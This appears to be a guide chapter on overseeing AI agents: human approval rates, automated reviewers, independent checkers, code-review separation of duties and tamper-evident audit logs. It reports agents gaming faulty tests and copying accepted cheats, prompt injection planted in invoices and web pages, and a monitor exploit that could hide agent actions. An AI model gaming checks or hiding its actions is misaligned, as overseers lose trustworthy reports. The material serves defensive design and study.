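Even with all these precautions, a person may approve a clear, accurate request without reading it. The largest test of this appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), a post about the company's coding agent. A research vendor gave coding tasks to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

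The testers had less to lose than most users, since they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check. But other experiments also found that people miss a lot:

| Experiment | Participants | Bad requests or behaviour | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
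| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 45% with the plainest screen, 76% with the fullest |
| Yan | 113 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% when people approved every action |
| Li, Dai and colleagues | 303 people | A compromised agent deceiving its user | 8.6% |

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The seven actions counted as bad were ones the user had not asked for, but not all were harmful. One was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Of the 34 people who had to approve or reject each action, 30 allowed the call.

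*Are You Sure?* (2026), by Li, Dai and colleagues, studied people doing ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had manipulated. The participants were not looking for attacks. The paper concludes that a warning works best when it interrupts the task and takes little effort to check.

People caught bad requests most often in the two experiments where such requests were common, and far less often where they were rare. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that rarity was the cause. Still, real approvers rarely see a dangerous request, so Emil should not expect them to do as well as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers. An approver's confidence is also a poor guide to whether the work is sound. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. They often missed hidden defects while feeling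 sure of the work, but readily caught errors that caused a visible failure.

### What a 93% approval rate means

A high approval rate does not prove that approvers are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. People who doubt that human approval works often cite Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the rate was 97%. If 20 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect approver accepts 98%, while one who accepts 93% could be refusing 70 harmless requests and approving all 20 dangerous ones.

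Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the high approval rate as a sign of reflexive clicking. It points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. That shows they pay attention to plans, but people also reject plans because they would prefer a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence, since users should have refused every one.

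Emil can run a similar test. Every few weeks, the approval service could show an approver a fake request to delete the only working backup, which does nothing if approved. The share of fake requests that approvers refuse measures their attention better than any approval rate.

### Whether sign-off can keep up

Suppose a company's agents make 1,200 requests a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each. Approval then takes 10 hours, more than one person's working day. If only 2% of the requests need approval, the approver can spend five minutes on each of those 24 and still finish in two hours. This approach depends on choosing the right 2%, because nobody reviews the other 1,176.

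Some projects move too fast for anyone to approve each step. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, to the Rust programming language. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. If the new version was about as long, a person would have had to read more than one line a second for 12 hours a day to get through it in that time. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but the pace is still a problem for anyone who wants a person to approve every action.

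The Bun rewrite is weaker evidence against requiring approval for a few serious actions, because programmers can discard bad code before they release it but can't always recover a deleted database. The project also had other checks, including trial runs and adversarial review, according to Willison (2026). So the dispute is mostly about ordinary work. There are four main ways to reduce the number of approvals that work needs.

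An owner can reduce the number of approval requests by setting limits in advance and letting the agent work freely within them. In the pricing scheme that Parkinson and colleagues propose, an agent that uses up its budget sends its owner one combined request instead of many small ones. Letting users write their own rules may not help as much. Yan had one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They blocked about 40% of all unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for people who reviewed every action individually.

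A person can approve a whole plan instead of each step, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans. But approving a plan to "remove old backups" lets the agent decide which backups are old. The plan should list each backup to be deleted, and the enforcement point should refuse any deletion that isn't on the list.

An agent can work without approvals in a sandbox (a closed environment), and a person approves only what leaves it. This suits code and drafts but is of little use for an agent whose job is to restart a live server. Anthropic notes that sandboxes take effort to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability, and that any task that needs the network weakens the isolation.

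**Automated review with escalation.** Software can judge each request and involve a person only when necessary. Claude Code's "auto mode" does this with a second model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into an approval, and text planted in a document doesn't reach it directly. Anthropic gave these error rates when it introduced the system:

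| Test | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Allowed the action | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed the action | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use, but it is based on only 52 cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

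Later results vary with the test. In the August experiment, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people caught 13.6%. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, it missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks prepared with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an early version missed 81% of the risky actions in a test built from 128 ambiguous scenarios. Many of those actions never reached the reviewer, because auto mode lets an agent edit files inside its own project without a check.

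If six of the company's 1,200 daily requests were dangerous, then at the original error rates about one dangerous action would be allowed and five harmless ones blocked. A person who reviewed every blocked request would see about ten a day, half of them dangerous. Claude Code instead returns most refusals to the agent so it can try something safer, and involves the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

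Escalation still depends on the person who reviews the escalated actions. In Yan's experiment, an automated reviewer sent participants all seven unrequested actions and only three others, and the participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested ones. They did no better than the group that had to review all 18 actions.

Emil should have both a person and an automated reviewer check requests to delete backups or restart the payment server. A dangerous request then goes through only if both miss it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

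### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. Under the article, they should stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For most high-risk systems, the article does not require a person to approve each action in advance. A company could comply by having someone monitor the system and step in when necessary, if that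 is enough for the risks involved.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which identifies people from a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One of them can be the person operating the system. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face scanners that unlock doors.

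Two checkers catch more false matches if they work separately. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in 25. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and goes along with it, the rate stays at one in five. Even when they work separately, two people looking at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake, so the real rate is probably between those two figures.

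EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where they consider it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Article 14, one of the postponed high-risk duties, will not usually apply to Emil's maintenance agent, but he could still use the two-person rule for the few irreversible deletions.

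## Validating an agent's outputs with an independent checker

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do its work badly. The invoice agent might match an invoice to the wrong order and recommend that Ben approve it, and no permission check would stop it. Farah validates each version of the agent before release, much as banks validate their models, but even a good version makes mistakes. The company therefore also needs to validate individual recommendations independently, using a checker that did not produce them. The checker can be a set of fixed tests and rules, a second AI system or a person.

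### What each checker catches and misses

Fixed rules cost little to run, produce the same result for the same input, and are unaffected by instructions hidden in an invoice. The company could reject any invoice whose total exceeds the order, whose number has appeared before, or whose bank account differs from the one in Ana's records. But an invoice for 20 chairs could pass all three rules even if someone had noted in the delivery record that six arrived broken, because none of the rules checks for damage.

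A second model could read the note and flag the invoice. Ben might then remember agreeing by phone to keep the broken chairs in return for a discount on the next order. Neither the rules nor the model could account for that agreement, because no record mentions the call. But Ben is much slower than either, and approvers miss many bad requests even when they have the facts.

Programmers combine checkers in a similar way. GitHub's rule-based tool, CodeQL, searches a program for known vulnerability patterns, while its AI scan also looks for flaws in business logic, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). Access-control flaws, which let users do things without permission, are hard to find with ordinary tests because the software appears to work normally. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*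 (2026) reports that an AI system from the security company Palo Alto Networks found such flaws in open-source projects.

AI checkers also flag possible problems that people have to investigate. When the security firm Forescout studied networking software, the automated analysis took about 10 hours and validating its results took about 80 more. The researchers confirmed 99 of the 312 candidate vulnerabilities.

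Some faults appear only after release, when a program handles real traffic or interacts with other services. Help Net Security cites a study by the monitoring company New Relic in which code from AI caused almost twice as many critical faults in running software as code that engineers had written and their peers had reviewed. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of who wrote the code from the effect of peer review.

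### How much a second check removes

The share of outputs that are wrong and pass two checks is:

share wrong × share of errors the first checker misses × share of those the second also misses

Suppose the invoice agent makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong.

| Checking | Errors that slip through | Share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5% |
| One checker that misses 20% of errors | 10 | 1% |
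| One checker that shares the agent's blind spots and misses 60% | 30 | 3% |
| The 20% checker, then one that misses a fifth of what it missed | 2 | 0.2% |
| The 20% checker, then one that repeats 90% of its misses | 9 | 0.9% |

The second checker could have the same score in both of the last two rows. If Farah tested it alone on all 50 errors, it might miss 10 either way. She needs to know whether the first checker missed the same 10, and she can't learn that from each checker's accuracy score.

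She can measure the overlap by giving both checkers the same recommendations with known errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure, which divides the number of cases where two models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. If each checker misses 10 of the 50 errors and they share nine misses, at least one is wrong on 11 errors, and the result is 9/11, or 0.82. If they share only two misses, the result is 2/18, or 0.11.

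Independent checkers also wrongly flag more recommendations between them. If each of two checkers wrongly flags 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, Ben has 19 to review when they always flag the same ones and about 38 when they are independent.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models often share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the overlap somewhat, because models with only a few wrong options to choose from will sometimes match by chance. Still, the result is a good reason not to let a majority overrule a single dissenting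 model.

Forecasting errors overlap as well. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation was 0.78 on 414 questions whose answers were unlikely to have leaked to the models. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other forecasts. Part of the models' correlation also does not reflect a shared flaw, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once.

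A model's confidence may not reveal a shared error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 hard science questions and found that both were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. They gave the same wrong answer to only 12 questions, too few to rule out chance agreement.

Choosing a checker from a different company may not make it more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges on sets of human preferences and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. More accurate judges did not necessarily make more independent errors.

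A second provider did help in code review. GitHub tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 219 proposed changes from open-source projects, using the benchmark described in *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026). With a budget of $3 per review, the two models together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%. Adding the second provider therefore reduced the number of missed critical bugs by about an eighth at no extra cost. GitHub sells this kind of review, but the comparison is fair in that both setups had the same budget.

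Diversity may have been more useful here because of how the system combines findings. When a code reviewer points to a specific fault, someone else can confirm it even if every other reviewer missed it, but a vote can discard it. In GitHub's cheapest review tier, Lite, four reviewers vote, and Help Net Security notes that a bug spotted by only one of them can fall below the threshold. In the next tier, Balanced, three reviewers look for faults and another checks their findings. GitHub estimates that Lite catches 57% of issues at a median cost of $0.19 per review, and Balanced catches 61% at $1.18. Balanced also uses a stronger model, so dropping the vote may not account for the whole improvement.

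### Models that judge their own work

A model may also favour its own output, which researchers call self-preference. This is difficult to measure because a model that prefers its own wrong answer may be unable to tell that the answer is wrong. As a baseline, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) has the judge also assess a wrong answer to the same question from another model of similar ability. Only the judge's extra preference for its own answer counts as bias.

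Suppose a judge wrongly prefers its own answer in 40% of hard cases and the other model's in 35%. Its self-preference is then five percentage points. For a company choosing a checker, the 40% matters more, because all of those errors would pass the check, whether self-preference or lack of knowledge caused them.

The bias can extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found a preference for models from the judge's own family, and one that found a preference for models that merely behave like the judge. In the paper's own experiment, no judge scores its own output. Every judge scores answers from every family, which helps separate bias from real differences in quality. Dana therefore shouldn't assume that a larger model from the same developer is a neutral judge of the invoice agent.

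Telling an LLM judge who wrote an answer can bias it for or against that answer, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Farah can easily reduce this risk by removing the agent's name from whatever the checker reads.

### What independence requires

Farah should choose a different model for the checker, but the evidence suggests that this alone may achieve little. She also has to control what information the checker receives, who gains from its verdict, which account it uses and whether it can change the work.

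The checker should read the invoice, order and delivery record directly. If the agent misread 10 chairs as 100 and the checker sees only the agent's summary, the numbers will look consistent. The checker should also reach its own verdict before it sees the agent's. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal reason for this. When two outside sources are wrong equally often, a model will adopt more errors from the one whose mistakes resemble its own.

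Reading the original invoice exposes the checker to any instruction planted there. A second model might follow that instruction just as the first did, so the company still needs the rule that compares bank accounts, which instructions in an invoice cannot override.

The people who run the checker should not benefit when it approves an output. Dana wants her agent to look accurate, so Farah should write the checker's instructions and choose its test cases. Nobody should judge the checker by how many invoices it clears.

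The checker also needs its own credential so that the invoice agent cannot approve its own recommendation. The checker's account should only be able to read the three records and write a verdict.

A checker that finds a fault in a recommendation should send it back with a reason. If the checker corrects it instead, it becomes one of the makers, and nobody independent has reviewed the correction. Anthropic follows this division in Claude Ship, a set of agents that handle code changes. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that one agent, PR Steward, repairs faults that reviewers find but cannot approve or merge the result.

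### What happens when agents see a cheat succeed

Even a good checker can fail to stop bad work from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, where each working session in each round counts as one agent. About 16,000 of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, and the rest used five other commercial models.

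Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Its instructions forbade it to bypass tests or write code that recognised particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the fault. Agents cheated by making the test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer it required.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating submission labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

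The teammate's example explains only part of the rise from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and a third of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. In a later experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

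The 94% comes from agents that were doing the work, so it is not an error rate for AI checkers. One experiment did include a checker, a reviewer built on GPT-5.6 Luna. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats written by the same model. Two copies of a model therefore don't always share a blind spot, at least when the rule is explicit and the violation is visible in the code.

However, the reviewer's verdicts did not stop the cheating from spreading. The workers could still see the rejected cheats, and 59 of 172 went on to cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected work from the shared file would help, but doing so is a sensible precaution. The experiments also leave open whether a checker becomes more lenient after seeing other checkers approve bad work.

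Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a second problem, where they had nothing to copy. Within one conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first file was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Farah should therefore start the checker in a new session for each invoice, so that one bad verdict doesn't influence the next.

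Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled "accepted". The experimenters arranged these warnings, and agents outside the experiment may not give any. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident where agents picked up exploits from one another on a message board, and found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. It suggests that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they may not have been typical.

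### Agreement among agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to have several agents approve an action with moderate stakes, and to add a person's approval when the stakes are high. Extra approvals from agents help less when the agents tend to make the same errors.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 requested actions are bad and each approving agent misses 20% of them. One agent lets 10 through on average. If three agents must all approve an action and their errors are independent, fewer than one bad action gets through on average. But if the second and third agents each repeat 90% of the misses that reach them, about eight get through, so the two extra agents together catch only about two more.

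An attacker can make the overlap worse, and the agencies themselves warn that a compromised agent can exploit trust and consensus among other agents. Agreement among agents is therefore weak protection for actions with moderate stakes, unless the agents read different material and check it in different ways. A fixed rule and one model that can read the original records may work better than three models that read the same request. The approvers shouldn't see one another's votes, and one objection should be enough to stop the action.

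The advice on high stakes is sounder because a person may know things that none of the agents do. In the same example, a person who catches 60% of the bad actions that reach her reduces the remaining eight to about three. With only one agent before her, she would reduce 10 bad actions to four, so she stops far more than the two extra agents do. She may catch far fewer if the screen opens with "approved by three agents". The company should show her the evidence first, and the agents' verdicts only after she has recorded her own.

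### Who may approve code that Copilot wrote

Programmers have long used separation of duties in code review. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, and many teams require someone else's approval before merging it into the main version of the code. GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, complicates this rule because its cloud agent can write the code and open the pull request itself.

Suppose Dana asks Copilot to rewrite the code that matches invoices to orders, and the pull request names Copilot as its author. If Dana could approve it as the second party, she could get any change she liked into the program by asking Copilot to write it. Each change would satisfy the team's two-participant rule without another person seeing it.

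GitHub closes this loophole by treating the person who assigned the task much like an author. If a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count, so another reviewer must approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request. When an automation starts Copilot on a schedule or after an event, GitHub treats the pull request as the work of whoever created the automation, and that person can't approve it.

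The rule only takes effect in a repository that requires approvals, so Emil has to turn that requirement on. He should also check whether the rule covers any other coding agent with its own GitHub account.

A newer option weakens the requirement for a second person. In September 2026, GitHub began letting administrators authorise Copilot's code reviewer, which is separate from the agent that writes code, to give approvals that count towards the required number. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that the option is off by default and can be limited to certain files. If Emil turns it on and requires only one approval, Dana can write a change and merge it with Copilot's approval alone. GitHub (2026) had already extended automatic reviews to pull requests from Copilot's agent. Before enabling approvals, Emil should test whether they would count for those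 pull requests too, since Copilot could then both write and approve a change.

The reviewer has two other gaps. First, it reads its custom instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change. GitHub does this so that developers can test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets whoever writes the change rewrite the instructions for reviewing it. Second, the reviewer skips some types of file, including those that list the outside software a program depends on. Emil should require a person's approval for changes to the instruction files or the skipped files. GitHub also advises customers to supplement Copilot's feedback with human review.

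Anthropic's Claude Approvals reads its policy from the main branch, so a pull request cannot loosen the rules that apply to it. But a careless policy can still remove the second person. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a change's author can count as one of the required people, so a rule that requires one person may not require anyone else to look. Claude can also approve a change that nothing has reviewed, unless the policy requires a completed review first.

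Anthropic's Claude Code team merges some changes without human approval. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of a post by the company, describes how a model sorts each change by risk. Low-risk changes, such as documentation, need no human approval if they pass the automated reviews. Ordinary product changes need one approval, and the riskiest need two. A second model can flag a change for human review even when its risk level doesn't require it.

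Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the team also relies on tests, trials with its own staff and gradual releases. The team can also reverse only the faults that someone notices, so a flaw that gave an agent too much access might never appear in the figures. Emil should therefore list in the policy the files that control payments and permissions, and require two people for any change to them, whatever risk level a model assigns.

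## Auditing data flows and agent actions

A checker judges an agent's work before it takes effect. An auditor uses logs to work out afterwards what the agent did, which is possible only if software recorded its actions at the time.

### What an auditor must be able to reconstruct

For any action an agent takes, an auditor needs to know which data the agent read, where the data came from, where the agent sent it and which tools it called. The auditor also needs to know which permission was in force, who delegated the task and who approved the action.

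Ordinary logs rarely contain all of this. Shah and Kathrotia describe researchers who ran existing agent logs through a program that checks whether events follow rules about their order. Those logs rarely included approvals and never included times. On a public collection of multi-agent failures, the best of three early methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases.

Most of the missing information concerns hand-offs. The software around a model keeps moving text: from a web page into the model's context, from a long conversation into a shorter summary, from a summary into memory, and from an agent to a sub-agent. Any of these moves can go wrong while every tool call looks normal. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want a record of each one. The surrounding software should write it, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Each record contains:

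- the type of hand-off, the session, the step, the time and a link to the previous record
- the component that acted, the person responsible, the permission or approval in force, and how many times the agent has used that approval
- an identifier for everything that went in, a hash of it, and labels for how trustworthy and how sensitive it is
- the same details for everything that came out
- the checks that ran, their results, and any restrictions from the user that still apply
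- for actions and rollbacks, identifiers for the saved state of the files, the conversation, the memory and the model's server

A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. The list includes the server's state because a rollback can restore the files but leave the abandoned text on the server. In one set of tests, this leftover text changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases.

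### Tracing one customer's record

Suppose Hugo, who handles complaints, asks a returns agent to have a courier collect a faulty chair from a customer, Ms Holm. He adds that her phone number must not leave the company. A week later, she complains that the courier rang her. Greta finds these records:

| Step | Hand-off | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hugo to the agent | A restriction: the phone number stays inside the company |
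| 2 | Customer database to the agent | Record C-5520, with name, address and phone number; permission to read this record for Hugo |
| 3 | The agent's context to a shorter summary | The phone number is still there; the restriction is not |
| 4 | The agent to a booking sub-agent | The summary; permission to book one collection |
| 5 | The sub-agent to the courier | Name, address and phone number; Carla's approval of the cost |

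The full entry for step 5 might read:

```
record:       4187
previous:     9c41a7e07b...
time:         2026-12-08T09:04:31Z
session:      return-311, step 5
hand_off:     action
actor:        booking-sub-agent
acting_for:   hugo, through returns-agent
permission:   book one collection, expires 09:15Z
approval:     AP-2231, by carla, use 1 of 1
tool:         book_collection
input:        summary-3, from customer-db/C-5520
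input_hash:   51d0c2984f...
labels:       company record, personal data
sent_to:      courier-service
sent_fields:  name, address, phone
restrictions: none
checks:       courier on approved list: pass
result:       accepted
```

Nothing in this entry looks wrong by itself. The courier is on the approved list, the permission is valid and Carla's approval is genuine. Greta finds the fault by tracing the input back to step 3, where software shortened the agent's context and dropped Hugo's restriction, so it never reached Carla or the sub-agent.

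This kind of loss is common. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, programs that shorten an agent's context kept only 17% of users' restrictions on average. Extracting the restrictions separately and pinning them preserved most. A log of tool calls would have shown Greta steps 2 and 5 but not why the number went out.

She should also check that each step was authorised. Zhou and Zhang argue that a record needs separate authorisation for each boundary it crosses, because permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to send it. Here the agent had permission to read the phone number and the sub-agent had permission to book a collection, but nobody had authorised giving the number to the courier. An information-flow rule could have blocked the transfer as it happened.

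Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 simulated runs, half of them with a planted fault:

| What the log covers | Faults detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard software tracing | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Every hand-off | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

When they removed the fields that link inputs to outputs, the last figure fell to 48.3%. They chose the six kinds of fault themselves and designed the records to expose those faults, so the log would probably do worse on failures that nobody anticipated.

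### Who controls the log

If Emil controlled the log, he could hide a permission he had granted himself. An agent that controlled it could follow a planted instruction to delete the records of its actions. The log therefore belongs on a separate system that Emil does not administer. The software around the agent can add records there but can't change or delete them, and the agent has no credential for the system. Greta only needs to read the log.

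NIST's SP 800-53 has a family of controls for audit records. One of them, AU-3, requires each record to establish what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who or what was involved. AU-9 requires an organisation to protect both the records and the logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion. NIST also lists optional additions to AU-9 and includes some of them in its default sets for systems where a failure would do moderate or high harm:

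| Addition to AU-9 | What the organisation does | In the default set for |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | Writes records to media that nobody can overwrite | None |
| (2) | Stores records on a physically different system or component | High harm |
| (3) | Protects records with cryptography | High harm |
| (4) | Lets only some privileged users manage logging | Moderate and high harm |
| (5) | Requires two people to approve moving or deleting records | None |
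| (6) | Gives chosen privileged users read-only access | None |

NIST made the fourth addition because privileged users under audit could switch off logging or alter the records. No default set of controls includes the two-person rule for deletion, so even a federal agency has that rule only if it chooses to adopt it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to review any agent's request to delete logs. Greta and the outside accountant should decide on these requests together, because Emil and Dana both have something to hide if the agent has misbehaved. The log should keep an entry showing who asked, why, and which records were deleted. Routine deletion doesn't need an agent, so Greta should investigate an agent's request as a possible attack.

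### What a hash chain proves

In a hash-chained log, each record includes the hash of the one before it. If rₙ is the content of record n and H is the hash function, then

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

If someone removes "phone" from record 4187, that record's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in record 4188. To hide the edit, they have to recompute record 4188 and every record after it.

Anyone who fully controls the store can do that quickly, and the new chain will be consistent throughout. He can also delete the most recent records without breaking the chain. Shah and Kathrotia say their design isn't meant to stop such an operator. The remedy is to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere he can't reach. If the company's accountant receives it every hour, the accountant can detect any change Emil makes to records older than the last copy, but not changes to records made since then.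 The Agent Flight Recorder, a system Shah and Kathrotia describe, can publish its hashes on a public ledger instead.

With an outside copy, a hash chain shows that the records have not changed since the copy was made, but not that they were true. Attackers can create false entries, for example by planting a line in a web page that attributes its text to the company's own database. In one experiment, a single planted line of this kind defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by having software label text according to the tool call that returned it, regardless of any source named in the text.

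The chain also doesn't show that the log is complete, because an action that nobody recorded leaves no gap. Greta can look for missing records by comparing the log with one kept by somebody else. If the courier bills the company for 41 collections and the log contains 40, an agent or an employee booked one by another route.

### Records of training data

Greta needs similar records for training data, and needs them for longer, because a fault in that data can affect everything the model does later. Suppose Dana trains the invoice agent's model further on 20,000 old invoices and Ben's decisions about them. For each batch, the company should record where it came from, what gives the company the right to use it, who changed it and how, and which versions of the model were trained on it.

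If 30 of the invoices turn out to be from a fake supplier, the company can use these records to find the model versions that learned to treat them as normal. The records also help when a person withdraws consent to the use of their data. Deleting the batch does not remove what the model learned from it, so the company may have to retrain the model or stop using it.

Dana shouldn't check these records alone, since she wants the data for her agent. Before training, Farah can compare a sample with the original invoices, check the consent and save a hash of the approved batch. Afterwards, Greta can compare it with the hash of the batch Dana used. If they differ, somebody changed the data after Farah approved it.

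The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage training data in a way that covers its origin, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, and preparation such as labelling and cleaning. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. A company that buys such a model therefore has only a summary of most of the training data and can keep full records only of the data it adds.

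Agents also save notes for later sessions, and these notes can influence them much as training data does. When software merges notes, it may keep a claim but drop the limits on its use. "The courier may have Ms Holm's address for this return" could become "the courier may have customers' addresses". Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that found this kind of loss in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each note with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. The company also has to keep the original session's records for as long as the note exists, or Greta won't be able to trace the note to its source.

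### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the Act, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. These logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

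Remote biometric identification systems must also record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. An auditor can then check whether two people confirmed each match.

The logging articles don't require separate storage or hash chains, so a provider could comply with a log that its own administrators can edit. Six months is also short for finding fraud. An accountant who reviews the books each January might discover a false payment from March after the company has deleted the log. The provider must keep the system's technical documentation for 10 years after putting the system on the market. NIST lets the organisation decide how long to keep logs. For an agent involved in payments, the company could sensibly keep the log for as long as it keeps its accounts.

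These are among the postponed high-risk duties.

### Where logs fall short

**Volume.** Shah and Kathrotia's records average 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand hand-offs produces about half a megabyte. A million such runs a day would produce half a terabyte, not counting the full text the agents read. For agents that use a screen, the screenshots from one run can take up hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes. Writing each record takes a median of less than a tenth of a millisecond, so storage is a bigger problem than speed. A company can save space by deleting the full text early and keeping the hashes, but a hash can only confirm a text that somebody still has. Attackers may also flood a log to hide an action. NIST's AU-5 control requires organisations to decide in advance what happens when logging fails, and for a payment agent the safest choice is to stop the agent.

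**Tools outside the monitored boundary.** The company's log ends when the courier accepts the booking. If the courier passes Ms Holm's number to a subcontractor, only the courier's records can show it, and Greta can see those only if the contract allows it. Agents' actions inside the company can also escape monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026 and found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the nonprofits that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

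When several programs share an account, its credentials don't identify which one acted. The company may still be able to work out which program made a booking if its own software recorded every call.

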